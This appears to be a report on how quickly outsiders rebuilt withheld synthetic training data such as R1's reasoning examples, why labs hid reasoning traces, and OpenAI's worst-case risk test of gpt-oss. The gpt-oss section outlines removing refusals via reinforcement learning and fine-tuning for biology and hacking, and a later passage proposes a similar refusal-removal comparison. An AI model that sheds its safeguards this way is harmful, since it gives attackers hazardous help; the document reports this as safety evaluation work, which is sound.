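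Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, welcomed what DeepSeek disclosed. He told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that without a norm of sharing much of the development process, it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems are dangerous. But a commentary promoted in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults the study for "opaque training data disclosure". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero both for disclosing which public datasets it used and for explaining how it collected web pages.

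People who wanted to train their own student models didn't wait for DeepSeek's examples, because they could generate new ones with R1. *Open-R1*, a progress report Hugging Face published two weeks after R1's release, already lists several public datasets made with R1, including OpenThoughts-114k and an 800,000-example set that also used Google's Gemini. The hard part was running such a large model efficiently. Hugging Face's team could handle only eight requests at a time on 16 GPUs, so they moved to 32 GPUs.

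According to the front page of Hugging Face's *Open R1* project, the team published 220,000 mathematics solutions on 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, and models trained on them matched DeepSeek's student models. The claim covers only mathematics. On 26 May, the team released a broader dataset of 350,000 examples in mathematics, programming and science, which it used to train a copy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model.

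| Test | DeepSeek's student (%) | Hugging Face's rebuild (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.4 | 39.4 |

Guha and colleagues tested the same two models on 12 benchmarks. The rebuild averaged 47.2% and the original 42.9%, although the rebuild did worse on both sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

OpenThoughts, a public rebuild, improved quickly over four generations of 7-billion-parameter models. On AIME 2024, a predecessor trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3%, far below the 51.3% of DeepSeek's student model. The first OpenThoughts model scored 29.3%, the second 60.7% and the third 69.0%. The second generation, released in April 2025, also included the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. That generation was developed faster because it drew heavily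 on mathematics data from Hugging Face's public rebuild.

Hugging Face set out to reproduce three steps, and the project's front page marks only the first, the distilled student models, as complete. The other two involve R1's reinforcement learning (RL) and probably require large new problem sets. This fits the evidence from SERA and OpenSWE that worked solutions are cheap to replace, unlike material for RL.

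### How laboratories came to hide their models' reasoning

The R1 datasets were possible because R1 shows its full reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The first two reasons are commercial and the third is about safety, though monitoring the reasoning does not by itself require hiding it from users. OpenAI argued that it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies without making it unreliable for monitoring, and it did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training.

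Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 then displayed their long reasoning. Guha and colleagues note that this made it possible to train small models on that reasoning. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic started summarising the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models. By then, people had published hundreds of thousands of reasoning examples and could generate more with R1's weights.

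Hiding o1's reasoning seems to have slowed imitators for a few months at most. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the first version of o1 came out. DeepSeek also showed that a model could learn some of this reasoning behaviour without examples to copy. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

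But hiding a model's reasoning does stop others from training on it, which is the cheapest way to build a small reasoning model. In DeepSeek's comparison using a 32-billion-parameter model, RL alone was a poor substitute for training on R1's examples, so a small team with no visible reasoning to train on would have been set back much more than DeepSeek was.

### Developers that publish their data

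Some large developers release enough that outsiders have much less to rebuild. In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its training data, code and saved versions from several stages of training, so a researcher can trace a behaviour back to the stage that produced it. Ai2 is a non-profit with no closed model to protect, which makes this choice easier for it than for OpenAI.

NVIDIA is a commercial company, but it sells chips to the people who train on its data. It has published Nemotron models, large post-training datasets and persona collections over several years. The persona collections serve the same purpose as the personas Tencent withheld. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about a million of NVIDIA's reasoning examples, and it averaged 47.3% on their 12 tests. The same starting model averaged 55.3% when they trained it on their own data. NVIDIA's release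 gave another team a baseline to improve on, and NVIDIA can also use the improved public data.

### What the delays show

| What the developer kept | Public rebuild | Time since announcement | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca's training data | OpenOrca | Under 7 weeks | About 60% of Orca's reported improvement, in an early model |
| phi-1.5's textbooks | Cosmopedia | About 5 months | Similar amount of data; weaker model |
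| R1's 804,745 examples | Hugging Face's mathematics data | 3 weeks | Level in mathematics, by Hugging Face's account |
| The same | OpenThoughts, second version | About 10 weeks | Level with the 32-billion-parameter student |
| The same | Hugging Face's broader set | 18 weeks | Ahead on three of four tests |

The table has no row for Alpaca, Olmo 3 or NVIDIA's main datasets, because their developers published the data themselves.

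These delays are short mainly because the developers withheld the data while the teacher models remained available. Anyone could buy answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and anyone with enough GPUs could run R1. People rebuilding the data got the general idea from the papers and then needed money and time. In the one case where a developer hid the teacher's reasoning, others needed a new model before they could make comparable data.

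The table probably makes rebuilding look easier than it is, because teams that fail usually publish nothing. Open-R1's unfinished RL steps are visible only because the project had announced its plan. The table also leaves out withheld data that nobody tried to recreate, either because it was too difficult or because it wasn't worth the effort.

Private rebuilds are also missing, which biases the figures in the other direction. A company that recreated phi's textbooks in two weeks would have had no reason to tell anyone. The figures therefore reflect volunteers, universities and Hugging Face more than well-funded competitors, who may not have been delayed at all.

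The time in every row is also counted from a paper or model that showed the method worked. If Microsoft had never described Orca, the volunteers might have taken far longer to try the idea, or might have found it elsewhere the following month. The table therefore measures the effect of withholding the data while publishing the description, not the effect of publishing nothing.

None of these datasets taught a specifically dangerous skill. Volunteers rushed to copy R1's mathematics because the result was useful and they could publish it with pride. Fewer people would publicly rebuild a withheld dataset on attacking software, and those who most wanted it would work in private. Withholding might delay others longer in that case, but researchers would find it harder to know how much longer.

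### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

The best example of a careful attempt to measure how much a release adds to existing risk concerns model weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual safety test, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, reveals little about weights that anyone can retrain.

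They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good RL software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then simulated that attacker's work in three parts.

1. They removed the refusals with RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities survived.
2. They trained the model on biology, with a web browser and data from several sources. Because it was weakest at finding faults in laboratory procedures, they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. This was itself a small synthetic-data pipeline for a hazardous field.
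3. They trained it on capture-the-flag hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones that they had set aside.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others, and it was also worse at hacking. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

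The last comparison is the most relevant to marginal risk, since people could already download R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models without substantially advancing them. They had not retrained the rival models similarly, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, though SecureBio's involvement makes the result more credible.

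One result weakens the case that filtering training data limits what attackers can do. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed the dangerous material much more thoroughly.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI withheld the weights they retrained for the test and described their methods only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. At almost the same time, Amazon's team published the same kind of material, the code for Cyber-Zero. Its student models were much weaker than OpenAI's, which may justify part of the difference.

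### Why datasets rarely get such a test

The gpt-oss team could test the same weights that people would download. But a team testing a dataset or generator has to choose a student model, a teacher model, the rest of the training data and whether to add RL, and each choice changes the result.

Cost is another obstacle. SERA's developers could train a competitive coding agent for a few thousand dollars, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget at least a hundred times larger. OpenAI also had restricted biology tests, an internal model that didn't refuse requests and a committee to review the findings. Few university groups have any of these, and most publish data about mathematics or ordinary programming, where such a test would usually waste money.

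A smaller version would be practical for coding generators, the doubtful middle case. A team could train one student on its own data and another on the best data already public, remove the refusals from both, and compare them on public hacking tests. This would cost thousands of dollars for a model the size of Qwen3-32B. Amazon's researchers came close when they compared their students with the base model and the teacher, but their aim was to show how well the students performed.

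### What the papers' ethics statements cover

Authors usually discuss risks in a short statement near the end of a paper. Of four papers that appeared or were revised in 2025, three mention capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the developers who first had it to others.

| Paper | Does its discussion of risk mention diffusion? | What it concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
| Persona Hub, 2025 version | Yes | Copying a leading model's knowledge and abilities |
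| Cyber-Zero | Yes | Making hacking skills easier for attackers to obtain |
| CTF-Dojo | Yes | The spread of advanced hacking ability |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Jailbreaks, and fine-tuning that removes safeguards |

These four papers don't represent the field well. Two of them are about teaching models to hack, and Persona Hub is known partly for its warning, so papers on routine mathematics data probably mention diffusion less often. None of the three that mention diffusion estimates how much the release would add to it.

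In its ethics statement, DeepSeek considers what people might do to R1 itself but not what they might build from its answers. Yet it presents distilled models as a benefit to researchers and the public in the paper's introduction, and its experiments show how well R1's reasoning transfers. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate on its own and better when combined with a separate risk-control system, which people who download the weights can leave out.

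### Safety, commercial and legal reasons

The documents contain little evidence that developers withheld ordinary synthetic data for safety. Microsoft's phi-1 team gave a commercial reason for withholding, and DeepSeek gave no reason. Stanford's team published its data but gave safety as one of three reasons for limiting how the data could be used. OpenAI gave the clearest safety reason, but it was for keeping private the gpt-oss models that it had deliberately retrained to be dangerous.

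Tencent's reasons are harder to classify as commercial or safety-related, because the copying that Ge and colleagues feared threatens the leading companies' income at least as much as anyone's safety. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons in its explanation for o1. Outsiders can test a safety reason more easily when the developer names a threat and provides a measurement, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They can then check whether the threat still exists and ask for the material once it doesn't.
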